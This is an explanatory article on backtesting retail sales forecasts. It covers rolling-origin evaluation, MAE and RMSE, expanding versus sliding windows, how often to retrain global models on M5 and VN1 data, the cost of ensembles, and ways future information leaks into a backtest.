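# Backtesting Sales Forecasts: Rolling-Origin Evaluation and Forecastability

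## What is a backtest of a sales forecast?

A backtest of a sales forecast tests a forecasting method on past sales. The forecaster picks a date in the past, sets aside all data after it, forecasts sales for those months and compares the forecasts with what the business sold. Retailers, manufacturers and spare-parts suppliers use backtests to choose between methods and to judge how large the errors will be once a method is in use. Econometricians call these tests "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the forecaster only pretends not to know the outcome. Clark and McCracken use the term in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (2010).

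### Why a good fit is not enough

A planner with 36 monthly sales figures for one product must choose a way to forecast the next year. The obvious approach is to fit a few methods to those figures and keep the one that comes closest to them.

Suppose a planner has 36 months of sales and two candidate forecasts. One is the average of all 36 months. The other is a separate average for each calendar month, so the January forecast is the mean of three Januaries. Suppose also that the product has no seasonality, though the planner can't know this, and that sales vary independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 100 units. The calendar-month averages will then typically miss the 36 past months by about 82 units, and the overall average will miss them by about 99. In the fourth year, the overall average will be more accurate, with typical errors of about 101 units compared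 with 115 for the calendar-month averages.

The reversal occurs because each calendar-month average uses three observations, including the one the planner compares it with. This overlap multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − 1/3. For a new January, which isn't in the average, the multiplier is 1 + 1/3, because the noise in the average adds to the noise in the new month. With 36 observations in a single average, the two multipliers are 1 − 1/36 and 1 + 1/36, so the expected errors of fit and forecast are nearly equal.

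If the product had been strongly seasonal, the calendar-month averages would have been the right choice. But their squared error on the past data is never higher than the overall average's, so choosing by fit would favor them whether or not sales were seasonal. At the extreme, a polynomial with 36 coefficients fits all 36 months exactly, but its forecast for month 37 is usually absurd. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, in the section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, therefore recommends judging a method only on data that wasn't used to fit it.

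### The parts of a backtest

The planner can follow that rule by cutting the history at the end of September of the third year. The 33 months before the cut are the training data, from which each method takes its parameters. The three months after it are the test data. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecast may use, here 30 September, and the horizon is the number of periods the forecast reaches beyond it, so October lies at horizon one and December at horizon three. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

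$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ is the forecast made at origin $t$ for horizon $h$, $g$ is the method, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\mathcal{X}_t$ everything the forecaster knows at the origin. $\mathcal{X}_t$ can include facts about the future, such as the dates of public holidays, but only if the forecaster would have known them at the origin.

Splitting the sales history once gives the planner three errors, all from the same autumn. The planner can get more errors, from different times of year, by moving the forecast origin through the history and forecasting again from each new origin. This is called rolling-origin evaluation, or time-series cross-validation.

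The horizon to test depends on the lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. If the supplier needs two months and the planner orders once a month, an order placed at the end of December arrives at the end of February and has to last until the next delivery at the end of March. The planner therefore needs forecasts for January, February and March, so a method's accuracy one month ahead is not enough to judge it by. More generally, Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods in the situations in which people will use them.

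If a planner tries twenty methods on the same three test months and keeps the best, its score on those months will overstate its accuracy. A backtest therefore also needs a held-out period, a final stretch of data that the forecaster scores once and doesn't use to choose any model or setting. The M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart sales, had one. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), teams received 1,913 days of sales and spent almost three months forecasting the next 28 days, with up to five entries a day and a public ranking after each. The organisers then released the sales for those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the following 28, this time without feedback, and used only these forecasts for the final ranking.

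### Two measures of error

Both of the basic measures start from the difference between forecast and outcome. For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ and actual sales $y_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - y_i\right| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2}$$

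Both error measures are in units of the product. They treat large misses differently, because squaring makes one error of ten count as much as a hundred errors of one.

*Error measures*, a chapter of Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example in which MAE and RMSE favor different forecasts. Sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 is off by one every month, so its MAE and RMSE are both 1. A second forecast alternates with sales but is always half a unit too low, so both its measures are 0.5. If sales in one of the 10-unit months were 20 instead, the second forecast would still have the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but would have the higher RMSE (3.35 against 3.0). Whether one unusual month should change the ranking depends on what a large error costs the business.

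Forecasters can't use either measure to compare accuracy across products. An MAE of 15 is excellent for an item that sells 2,000 a month but very poor for one that sells 30, so they also use measures scaled by the error of a simple forecast.

### The methods that compete

The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so next January's forecast is last January's sales. A moving average takes the mean of the last few periods, such as three or twelve, which makes the forecast steadier but slower to react to changes in sales.

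Very simple forecasts are serious benchmarks. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen point out in their chapter *Low-hanging fruit* that some of them are the best possible forecasts for certain kinds of series. The naive forecast is optimal for a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, and the historical mean is optimal for sales that scatter around a fixed level. They also cite Steve Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts in several businesses did no better than the naive one.

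Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and corrects it each period by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest surprise:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ the latest month carries a weight of 0.2, the month before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on down. Fuller versions track a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same manner. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, usually works on changes from one period to the next, and predicts from earlier values and from its own earlier errors. (The "moving average" in its name refers to those errors and has nothing to do with averaging recent sales.)

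Gradient-boosted trees treat forecasting as a regression on a large table. Each row is one item in one store on one date, with columns for recent sales, price, promotion and day of the week. A decision tree sorts the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one value for each final group. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) reports that the leading M5 entries used LightGBM, a popular program of this type.

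Pretrained models are the newest kind of forecasting model. Their developers train a neural network on a large collection of series, and a retailer then applies it to its own sales without further training. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. They gave TimesFM the last 512 periods of each series and used its mean forecast, because in an earlier round its median forecast had fallen well below total sales in M5.

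The distinction between local and global models cuts across these families. Hewamalage and colleagues call a model local if its parameters are estimated from one series, and global if they are estimated from many series together. A global model still forecasts each item from that item's own recent sales, but it applies the same rule to every item. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA are normally local, while retailers usually train boosted trees across many items. A pretrained model is a global model whose training series came from elsewhere. The planner with 36 numbers and no other products cannot train a global model. For a planner with a thousand products, the items with short histories stand to gain most from one, because it can learn patterns from other items that a few months of sales would not show.

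The results of the M5 competition support including a simple method in every backtest. Makridakis and colleagues report that 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive, and only 7.5% beat exponential smoothing applied to each product in each store. Without a simple method for comparison, thousands of teams would have had no way to tell that their models were no more accurate than one. The results are only weak evidence against machine learning, since most teams entered a single submission and many may not have tried very hard. The five winners improved on exponential smoothing by more than 20%.

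### What a sales record holds

A row in a retailer's sales history gives the item, the store, the period (usually a day or a week) and the number of units sold. Better records also give the price and whether the item was on promotion, and some include calendar events that affect sales.

Sales can differ from demand, which is what customers would have bought had the item been in stock. When an item is out of stock, its recorded sales are zero regardless of how many customers wanted it. A method trained on sales learns to forecast sales, and a backtest scores it against sales too, so neither step reveals the difference. Zeros can also occur because a store didn't offer the product. In the M5 data, a missing price means that the store did not sell the product that week, so a zero for that week carries no information about customers.

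Much of the published evidence on retail forecasting comes from three public data sets. M5 covers three product categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) in Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Including totals by store, state, department and category, it has 42,840 series, and the forecasts had to add up across them. The Dominick's data are a by-product of pricing experiments that the University of Chicago's business school ran from 1989 to 1994 with Dominick's Finer Foods, a Chicago grocery chain that has since closed. The school's Kilts Center for Marketing now distributes the records. The centre lists "more than 3,500" product codes, whereas Mehrhoff, who converted the files to a more convenient format, counted 13,845 products after cleaning. According to *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador, supplied the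 third set for a 2018 competition with a horizon of 16 days, a little over half that of M5. Its size depends on how the data are prepared, and the table gives the count for Nixtla's *FavoritaData*, a version packaged for forecasting software.

| Data set | Period | Size | Recorded besides units sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 (Walmart) | Daily, 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016 | 3,049 products in 10 stores, 30,490 series | Weekly price, events, days on which food-assistance benefits can be spent | Makridakis and colleagues |
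| Dominick's | Weekly, 14 September 1989 to 7 May 1997 | 13,845 products in 93 stores | Price, profit margin, promotion code | Mehrhoff; Kilts Center for Marketing |
| Corporación Favorita | Daily, January 2013 to August 2017 | 371,312 series | Promotions and holidays, but no prices | Nixtla; Iyer and Dabbeeru |

Results from M5 probably carry over to other grocers. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the statistical features of the M5 series with those of series from Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain, and found only small discrepancies. Three of the six authors had organised M5, so they had a stake in the result. The comparison also covered only retail, so it is not evidence that M5 results carry over to spare parts.

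### Where the idea came from

Armstrong and Grohman's *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972), on the American air travel market, is an early example of a backtest with a moving origin. Starting from 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, repeating the process until they had added 1967 and forecast 1968. This gave 21 forecasts per method (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). The average error was 5.8% for an econometric model based on price, speed, income and population, 19.3% for an extrapolation of the past ten years' growth, and 28.1% for the Federal Aviation Administration's expert forecasts.

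The econometric model was more accurate than the extrapolation, even though Armstrong and Grohman kept its parameters at their 1962 values and recalculated the extrapolation's growth rate every year. But they built the model after the events, as they admit in a footnote, trusting that they knew too little about air travel for hindsight to do much harm. The 21 forecasts also cover only six outcomes, and six of the forecasts are for 1968 alone, so they provide less evidence than 21 forecasts of separate outcomes would.

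Armstrong and Grohman used the moving origin to compare methods in a study. In *Sliding simulation* (1990), Makridakis used it to choose methods for making forecasts. His procedure runs several methods in parallel over past data and chooses among them by out-of-sample accuracy, never by fit. It chooses separately for each horizon, so one method may forecast next month and another next summer. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a 1982 forecasting contest, the procedure beat the contest's best single method by a large margin.

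A decade later the practice was common, but forecasters had not agreed on how to do it. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, observed that researchers had argued about which series to test and which error measure to use, but had never formally analysed how to run the test, and that this made studies hard to replicate or compare. For a single series, Tashman recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the model at each origin, and using more than one test period. Few forecasting programs of the time could do this adequately.

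## How is a rolling-origin backtest set up?

A rolling-origin backtest repeats one forecasting exercise from several past dates. To set it up, the planner chooses the length of the first training set, $T_0$, the horizon, $H$, and the step, $s$, which is the number of periods the origin moves each time. The history has $T$ periods, not counting any held-out period at its end. The planner then works through these steps:

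1. Place the origin $t$ at period $T_0$.
2. Fit each method to the data up to and including period $t$.
3. Forecast periods $t+1$ to $t+H$ with each method.
4. Compare the forecasts with actual sales, and store each error with its origin and its horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by $s$ periods and return to step 2, as long as $t+H$ is no later than $T$.
6. Average the stored errors for each method at each horizon.

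### Counting the origins

The last usable origin is period $T-H$, because each forecast needs $H$ later periods to compare it with. The number of origins is therefore

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_0 - H}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and the 1 counts the first origin. For the planner with 36 months of sales, a first training set of 24 months and a horizon of three, the numerator is 9. A step of one month gives 10 origins, at months 24 to 33. A step of three months gives 4, at months 24, 27, 30 and 33. (The single cut at the end of September, month 33, is the last origin in both cases.)

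With a step of three, the four test windows lie end to end and the planner forecasts each month of the third year once. With a step of one, the windows overlap. The ten origins give 30 forecasts, but these still cover only 12 months, and most months have three forecasts each. A strike in July would therefore distort three of the 30 errors. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) has an extreme overlap, with neighboring windows sharing 399 of their 400 days. It therefore treats the percentage of windows with a positive result as a description, not as a count of independent trials.

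A longer step removes the overlap but can tie each horizon to particular months. With a step of three, every forecast one month ahead is for January, April, July or October, and the only forecast for December is three months ahead. If the errors are larger at horizon three, the planner can't tell whether the longer horizon or the Christmas trade caused the increase. This doesn't matter to a business that orders only at the end of each quarter, because those are the only forecasts it will make. A step of one is better for a business that orders every month.

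The same thing happens with days of the week. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 359 test days, a 30-day horizon and a seven-day step, which gives 48 origins. All of them are Sundays, so its one-day-ahead score covers only Mondays. A step of five or eight days would have moved the origin through the whole week.

The formula assumes that every origin has a full test window. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, describes an alternative for short series. With 25 observations and a horizon of three, eight origins with full windows run from period 15 to period 22. The forecaster can instead use periods 17 to 24 as origins and shorten the last two test windows. This keeps eight origins and adds two observations to the first training set, but it gives fewer forecasts at longer horizons, with eight for one period ahead, seven for two and six for three.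 Armstrong and Grohman's 21 air travel forecasts also included fewer at longer horizons.

The drawback is that the horizons are no longer tested on the same origins, so a difference in accuracy between them may come from the periods tested. The search and COVID-19 study avoided this by using the same 373 origins for all 14 horizons.

Programs that build the training sets automatically may include one too many. R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation using fable* starts with 12 quarters of Australian beer production and adds one quarter at a time up to the second quarter of 2010, producing 207 training sets. The last one contains the whole series, so there is no later data to test its forecast against, and even at a horizon of one quarter there are 206 usable origins.

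### An example with eight periods

Suppose a product sold 12, 15, 11, 14, 18, 13, 16 and 12 units in eight successive periods. The planner wants to compare the naive forecast with two averages, one of all past sales and one of the last three periods. With a first training set of four periods, a horizon of one and a step of one, the formula gives four origins. The table shows each forecast, with its absolute error in brackets.

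| Origin | Sales in the next period | Naive forecast | Mean of all history | Mean of last three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 14 (4.00) | 13.00 (5.00) | 13.33 (4.67) |
| 5 | 13 | 18 (5.00) | 14.00 (1.00) | 14.33 (1.33) |
| 6 | 16 | 13 (3.00) | 13.83 (2.17) | 15.00 (1.00) |
| 7 | 12 | 16 (4.00) | 14.14 (2.14) | 15.67 (3.67) |
| MAE | | 4.00 | 2.58 | 2.67 |

The naive forecast does badly because sales swing around about 14, and it repeats each period's swing in the forecast for the next. A planner who had tested only from origin 4 would still have ranked it first, because sales then jumped to 18 and the naive forecast, at 14, happened to be slightly above both averages.

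The four origins don't show which average is better. The mean of all history leads by 0.09 units, but without origin 7 the mean of the last three periods would lead by 2.33 to 2.72.

### Choosing the training length and the horizon

The first training set has to be long enough for whichever method in the comparison needs the most data. The seasonal naive forecast needs 12 months. A method that estimates both a trend and a seasonal pattern needs at least 24, because one year of data isn't enough to tell whether high December sales reflect Christmas or growth. If the origin moves forward one month at a time, each month added to the first training set removes one origin.

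SAS's *Rob Hyndman on Time-Series Cross-Validation* gives an example with 48 months of sales, the first 36 of which are for training. This leaves 12 origins for forecasts one month ahead and 10 for forecasts three months ahead. The article suggests testing on about the last 20% of the history, with a test period at least as long as the forecast horizon.

A short first training set also gives each method less data at the early origins than it will have in use, which hurts methods with many parameters more than simple ones. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this problem disappears in long series. Many products don't have long series, and some have histories too short for several origins.

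For stock orders, the horizon is the lead time plus the review cycle, which is the time between orders. For the planner who orders every month with a two-month lead time, the horizon is three months. If the planner ordered once a quarter with the same lead time, it would be 2 + 3 = 5 months.

The SAS article instead treats the third week's forecast as the one that matters when a business can no longer affect supply or demand over the next two weeks. This suits decisions that concern only the third week, such as how many people to schedule. It doesn't suit stock orders, because sales in the first two weeks determine how much is left when the order arrives. A planner who orders stock should add up the three weekly forecasts from each origin and compare the sum with total sales over those weeks.

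Methods can rank differently when they are scored on the total than when they are scored on each period separately. A forecast that is two units too high in each of three months overshoots the total by six units. A forecast that is six units too high in the first month and three too low in each of the next two has a larger error in every month, but its total is exactly right.

On the eight-period series, a planner who needs totals over three periods has only two origins, 4 and 5, half as many as with a one-period horizon. The naive forecast misses the three-period totals by 9 units on average, and the two averaging methods each miss by 4.5.

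Scoring each horizon separately is also useful, because a single average over all horizons hides the differences between them. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the latest movements in a series may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while trend and seasonality matter most in a forecast 400 steps ahead.

Scores by horizon need many origins. In Svetunkov's demonstration, which uses eight origins, the errors of an ARIMA model are 10.3% of the average level one period ahead, 10.8% two periods ahead and 12.5% three periods ahead. This rise of about a fifth is due to chance, because the data are random numbers drawn independently around a fixed level and this particular model forecasts the same value for every horizon, so its expected error is the same at all three.

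The test should also cover a full year, since a method that works well in spring may fail before Christmas. The test windows of the ten monthly origins from month 24 to month 33 include every month of the third year, but the forecasts one month ahead stop at October and those three months ahead begin in March. Covering all 12 months at each horizon takes 12 origins and therefore 38 months of sales. Each month is still tested only once per horizon, so one unusual December can determine how well a method appears to forecast Decembers.

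### Expanding or sliding window

At each new origin, the planner can keep all earlier data, which is called an expanding window, or drop the oldest, which is called a sliding window. In the eight-period example, the mean of all history uses an expanding window that grew from four periods to seven, and the mean of the last three periods uses a sliding window.

An expanding window gives steadier estimates as long as the past still resembles the present. Suppose monthly sales vary independently around a level of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a planner has 30 months of data. If the level hasn't changed, forecasting the next month with the mean of all 30 months (an expanding window) gives a root mean squared error of 20.3, and using the mean of the last six (a sliding window) gives 21.6. If the level instead rose to 130 after month 24, the mean of all 30 months is about 106, and the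 expanding window's error rises to 31.5. The sliding window's error is still 21.6, because all six months come from after the change.

How much the window matters depends on the method. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that dropping old data makes no difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which hardly use the distant past. With $\alpha = 0.2$, sales from more than 24 months ago together carry less than half a percent of the weight. By contrast, a boosted-tree model without a date column gives a row from five years ago the same weight as one from last month, so it may gain from a sliding window. A sliding window has to be long enough to contain the seasonal pattern, which means at least two years for monthly data. For shorter series, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest starting with an expanding window and switching to a sliding one once enough data have accumulated.

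A planner using a sliding window must choose its length, and trying many lengths makes it tempting to keep the one that favors a preferred method. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, studied this problem with exchange rates. They warn that repeating a test with different windows can show apparent predictive ability by chance, while testing only one window can miss real ability. They recommend evaluating the models over a wide range of window lengths and using a test that accounts for having tried many lengths. A planner can make a rougher check by seeing whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the window is a year longer or shorter.

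The backtest should also train on about as much data as the method will have in practice. *Model validation*, a set of course notes, makes this point about share prices. Analysts often fit models to one year of daily prices, so a backtest that trains on more than ten years tests a model they would never use. Most sales forecasters keep their whole history, which favors the expanding window. The rolling-origin function in R's forecast package also keeps the whole history unless the user sets a window length, according to R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*. The function's default horizon is one period, which is too short for most ordering decisions.

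### Refitting or updating

The planner also decides what each method does with new data. For example, the planner might estimate $\alpha$ for exponential smoothing from the first 24 months. When month 25 arrives, updating means using its sales to revise the estimated level while keeping $\alpha$ fixed, and refitting means estimating $\alpha$ again from all 25 months. For boosted trees, updating means putting the latest sales into the columns for recent sales, and refitting means growing new trees. Nixtla's *Incremental forecasting* describes an update function that extends each product's history and recalculates the columns without retraining the model. Retailers normally update pretrained models without refitting them.

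Refitting doesn't improve every forecast. In the eight-period example, the planner recalculated the mean of all history at each origin and got an MAE of 2.58. Keeping the first mean, 13, for all four forecasts would have given an MAE of 2.25. The later data were good, so the fixed mean did better by luck, but the example shows how little refitting can help when the level of sales is stable.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA at every origin, which takes little time, but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. The backtest should retrain the model on the schedule the business will use. If the business will retrain quarterly, a backtest that retrains monthly measures the accuracy of a different procedure.

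Early evidence favored frequent refitting. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (1998) reports that choosing the parameters again at every origin gave more accurate forecasts than choosing them once at the first origin. Both were better than using fixed values from the literature. Tashman's advice to re-estimate at each origin is consistent with these results. But the 1998 study also found that fixed smoothing parameters did well if the forecaster chose them using a whole collection of series. A global model extends this idea by fitting all its parameters to a collection of series.

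Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested options between fully refitting a model and not refitting it at all. Using two large collections of monthly and daily series, they found that re-estimating some of a model's parameters, without choosing its form again, could give similar or better accuracy with much less computing. They reached similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

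### How often to retrain a global model

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) is the most detailed test of this question on retail data. It compares ten global models. Five are standard machine-learning methods (linear regression, random forests and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and five are neural networks. The data come from M5 and from VN1, a 2024 competition with weekly sales from 46 mostly American online retailers.

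| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 28,298, daily | 15,053, weekly |
| First training length | At least 730 days | At least 157 weeks |
| Test period | 364 days | 52 weeks |
| Horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Step | 1 day | 1 week |
| Origins, by the formula | 337 | 40 |
| Retraining intervals | 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180 and 364 days | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 26 and 52 weeks |

All the training windows expand. At the longest retraining interval, Zanotti trained each model once and used it for the whole year. The main measure is RMSSE, which divides a model's squared errors by those of a naive forecast on the training data and takes the square root, so lower is better.

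Retraining less often hardly changed the accuracy of the point forecasts. On M5, the errors of every model except CatBoost stayed practically the same at all retraining intervals, with no statistically significant differences. On VN1, less frequent retraining reduced the errors somewhat. Never retraining lowered accuracy by less than 5% for most models.

Retraining mattered more when Zanotti scored forecasts of the range of likely sales, which planners use to set safety stock. On M5, these forecasts got steadily worse as the time between retrainings grew, by up to 5% or 6%, although the decline was not significant at intervals of up to a month or two. On VN1, they improved as the interval grew to about four weeks, then got worse.

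For each series, Zanotti also identified the interval with the lowest error. For point forecasts, this was typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. These figures are less exact than they look because, when accuracy barely changes with the interval, the best interval for a given product depends heavily on chance. Zanotti also picked the best intervals using the same test year on which the errors were measured.

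Zanotti assumes that demand follows stable patterns and attributes the results to the stability of both data sets, so the results don't show that a retailer could have skipped retraining in a year when shopping habits changed suddenly. The VN1 models also varied widely in accuracy, with RMSSE values from about 1.6 for the best neural network to 6.5 for linear regression. If retraining doesn't help a model with such large errors, that is weak evidence about a model that a retailer would want to use.

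### What retraining costs

Zanotti found that retraining every month instead of every week typically cut computing time by about 75%, mostly because retraining at every fourth of 40 weekly origins takes 10 training runs instead of 40. Never retraining cut the time by only about 90%, because making the forecasts takes time too. On M5, the savings for neural networks levelled off at around 50%.

Zanotti converted computing time to cost by assuming a price of $3.50 per computing hour and a retailer about the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores. Under these assumptions, the average cost of daily forecasts falls from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to about $250,000 with no retraining. The average cost of weekly forecasts falls from about $250,000 to $15,000.

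These sums depend heavily on the number of series. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) lists computing times for the M5 data that average about six hours per model for the whole test year with weekly retraining, or about $21 at $3.50 an hour. The $750,000 figure is this amount multiplied by about 35,000, the ratio of a billion series to the 28,298 in the experiment. A business with as many series as M5 would save about $14 a year by never retraining, so computing costs alone are no reason for it to stop.

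### Forecasts that keep changing

A better reason for a smaller business is that retraining can change forecasts without good cause. If September's forecast for December was 100 units and October's is 110, the planner may have to change an order already with the supplier. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured such changes as the absolute difference between forecasts for the same date from two successive origins, divided by their average. Here that is 10/105, or 9.5%. A step of one suits this measurement because it gives several forecasts for each date.

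The study used M5, VN1 and 2,557 daily series from M4, an earlier competition with data from finance, industry and other fields. With less frequent retraining, the point forecasts of most global models changed less from one origin to the next, and accuracy stayed about the same. Stability improved greatly for CatBoost and two of the neural networks. For daily data, the ranges of likely sales were about equally stable at nearly all retraining intervals. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and says weekly data usually allow intervals of up to eight weeks.

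Stability has no value on its own, since a forecast that never changes may be useless. When Zanotti fitted a local model, exponential smoothing, to each M5 series separately, longer intervals between refits made the forecasts more stable but steadily less accurate. This seems to conflict with Spiliotis and Petropoulos, who found that local models could manage with less refitting. The difference may arise because their best results came from partial refitting, while Zanotti compared full refits at increasing intervals. A planner with a few products and local models has little to gain from skipping refits, because refitting exponential smoothing takes little computing time.

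### Averaging several models

Forecasters often combine several models into an ensemble and average their forecasts, hoping the errors partly cancel. Every model in the ensemble needs training, so retraining takes more computation with each model added. In the ensembling study, Zanotti built eight ensembles from the ten models, averaging the two, three, four and five most accurate, and then the two, three, four and five fastest. The table shows four of these ensembles beside two single models, all retrained weekly.

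| Method | M5: RMSSE | M5: computing time | VN1: RMSSE | VN1: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.739 | 4.3 hours | 1.898 | 9 minutes |
| Simple neural network (multi-layer perceptron) | 0.804 | 4.9 hours | 1.554 | 16 minutes |
| Two most accurate models | 0.741 | 16.6 hours | 1.478 | 37 minutes |
| Five most accurate models | 0.748 | 30.6 hours | 1.550 | 8 hours |
| Two fastest models | 0.798 | 6.1 hours | 5.694 | 13 minutes |
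| Five fastest models | 0.750 | 21.1 hours | 3.664 | 61 minutes |

Zanotti concludes that ensembles consistently improve on most single models, but the evidence that they improve on the best single model, which is the comparison that matters to a planner, is weak. On M5, none of the eight ensembles had a lower RMSSE than XGBoost alone, and the average of the two most accurate models took almost four times as long. When Zanotti scored ranges of likely sales on M5, the best ensemble beat XGBoost by about 2% but used six times the computing. On VN1, averaging the two most accurate models gave an RMSSE about 5% lower than the best single model's, for a modest increase in computing time, but that single model gave better ranges than any ensemble. On both data sets, each model added to the ensembles of fast models lowered their RMSSE, but adding more models to the average of the two most accurate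 never did. The jump to eight hours of computing on VN1 comes from the random forest, which alone took almost seven.

Retraining less often did little harm to the ensembles' point forecasts. Without any retraining, errors rose by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1 for ensembles built from the fastest models. For the hypothetical large retailer, the average cost of daily forecasts from an ensemble fell from about $2.25 million to about $500,000, still roughly twice the cost of a single model without retraining.

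Zanotti chose the members of the ensembles of accurate models by their errors over the full test year, which a business couldn't have known at the start of that year. Even with this advantage, the ensembles didn't beat XGBoost's point forecasts on M5.

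## How does information from the future get into a backtest?

In a fair backtest, each forecast uses only information the planner would have had at the origin. Forecasters call breaking this rule data leakage. It usually happens by accident, and it makes errors look smaller than they will be in use. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that leaks are easier to cause and harder to avoid in forecasting than in most machine learning. In a rolling-origin test, data should move from the test set into the training set as the origin advances, and a program that moves them one period too early still produces plausible results.

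### Preparing the series before cutting it

Suppose a planner smooths noisy sales by replacing each period's figure with the average of that period and its two neighbors, and only then cuts the history. In the eight-period example, the smoothed value for period 4 is (11 + 14 + 18)/3 = 14.33. The 18 is the figure for period 5, which the planner is about to forecast. If the smoothed value at origin $t$ serves as the forecast for the next period, its error is

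$$y_{t+1} - \frac{y_{t-1}+y_t+y_{t+1}}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\left(y_{t+1} - \frac{y_{t-1}+y_t}{2}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the error of a plain average of the last two periods, a forecast the planner could have made at the time. The leak therefore removes exactly a third of every error. At origins 4, 5 and 6, the plain average has an MAE of 3.00 and the leaking forecast has an MAE of 2.00, lower than that of any of the three methods compared earlier at the same origins. Decomposing the whole series into trend and seasonality has a similar effect, because the estimated trend at any date usually draws on later sales too. Smoothing or decomposing only the data up to the origin, and repeating this at each new origin, prevents the leak.

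Scaling can also leak information from the future. Retailers often divide each product's sales by its maximum so that a global model can treat large and small products alike. If the maximum comes from the whole history, including the test period, a product whose scaled sales have never risen above 0.4 by the origin must reach 1 later, and the model can learn that such products will grow. The maximum should come from the training data alone.

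Columns that describe a product, such as its average daily sales or the strength of its seasonality, can also contain information from the future. If an item's sales took off in its fifth year, its five-year average includes that growth, even when the model is forecasting from year three. Hewamalage and colleagues advise computing such features from the training data and recalculating them as the origin moves, although this can take a lot of computation.

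### Inputs that arrive too late

At the end of September, a planner can use the previous month's sales to forecast October but not December, because November's sales aren't known yet. A backtest can easily include them by mistake if its table has one row per product and month, because the software fills the column for the previous month's sales from the complete history. In a 28-day forecast, a column for sales seven days earlier includes future sales from the eighth day onward, and a column for the average of the previous seven days includes them from the second day onward.

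One remedy is to fit a separate model for each horizon, using only sales from at least that many periods before the one being forecast. Another is to forecast one period at a time and feed each forecast back in as if it were a sales figure. According to Iyer and Dabbeeru, the winner of M5 averaged models of both kinds.

A backtest should also cut off the data at the hour when the business makes its decision. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses totals for the whole current day, so it can't run before midnight. Users who work from nine to five therefore receive the forecast on the day it is meant to predict.

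Some inputs describe the future itself, and the planner has to decide which of them the business would have known. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, forecast sales of hygiene products for a large retailer in Southeast Europe. They treated the calendar, store details and the retailer's own planned prices and promotions as known, and competitors' prices and stock availability as unknown after the origin. They also removed bookkeeping columns about stock to prevent leakage. (Opening stock, deliveries and closing stock together can reveal how much a store sold that day.)

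Weather is one of the unknown inputs. A planner who forecasts July's ice-cream sales from July's actual temperatures will get an accuracy that nobody could have achieved in June. The backtest should use the weather forecasts issued on or before the forecast origin and, for dates those forecasts don't cover, average temperatures for the time of year.

Prices and promotions are harder to classify. A sales record shows the price each store charged, including changes managers decided on after the origin. If a manager cut a price in the third week because the product wasn't selling, the recorded price gives the model information about demand in the first two weeks. Iyer and Dabbeeru say that retailers plan promotions in blocks of six to twelve weeks, so a planner may know about a promotion eight weeks ahead but usually not a year ahead. Dated copies of the promotion plan solve the problem. Without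 them, the planner can give the model only the regular price for dates beyond the usual planning block.

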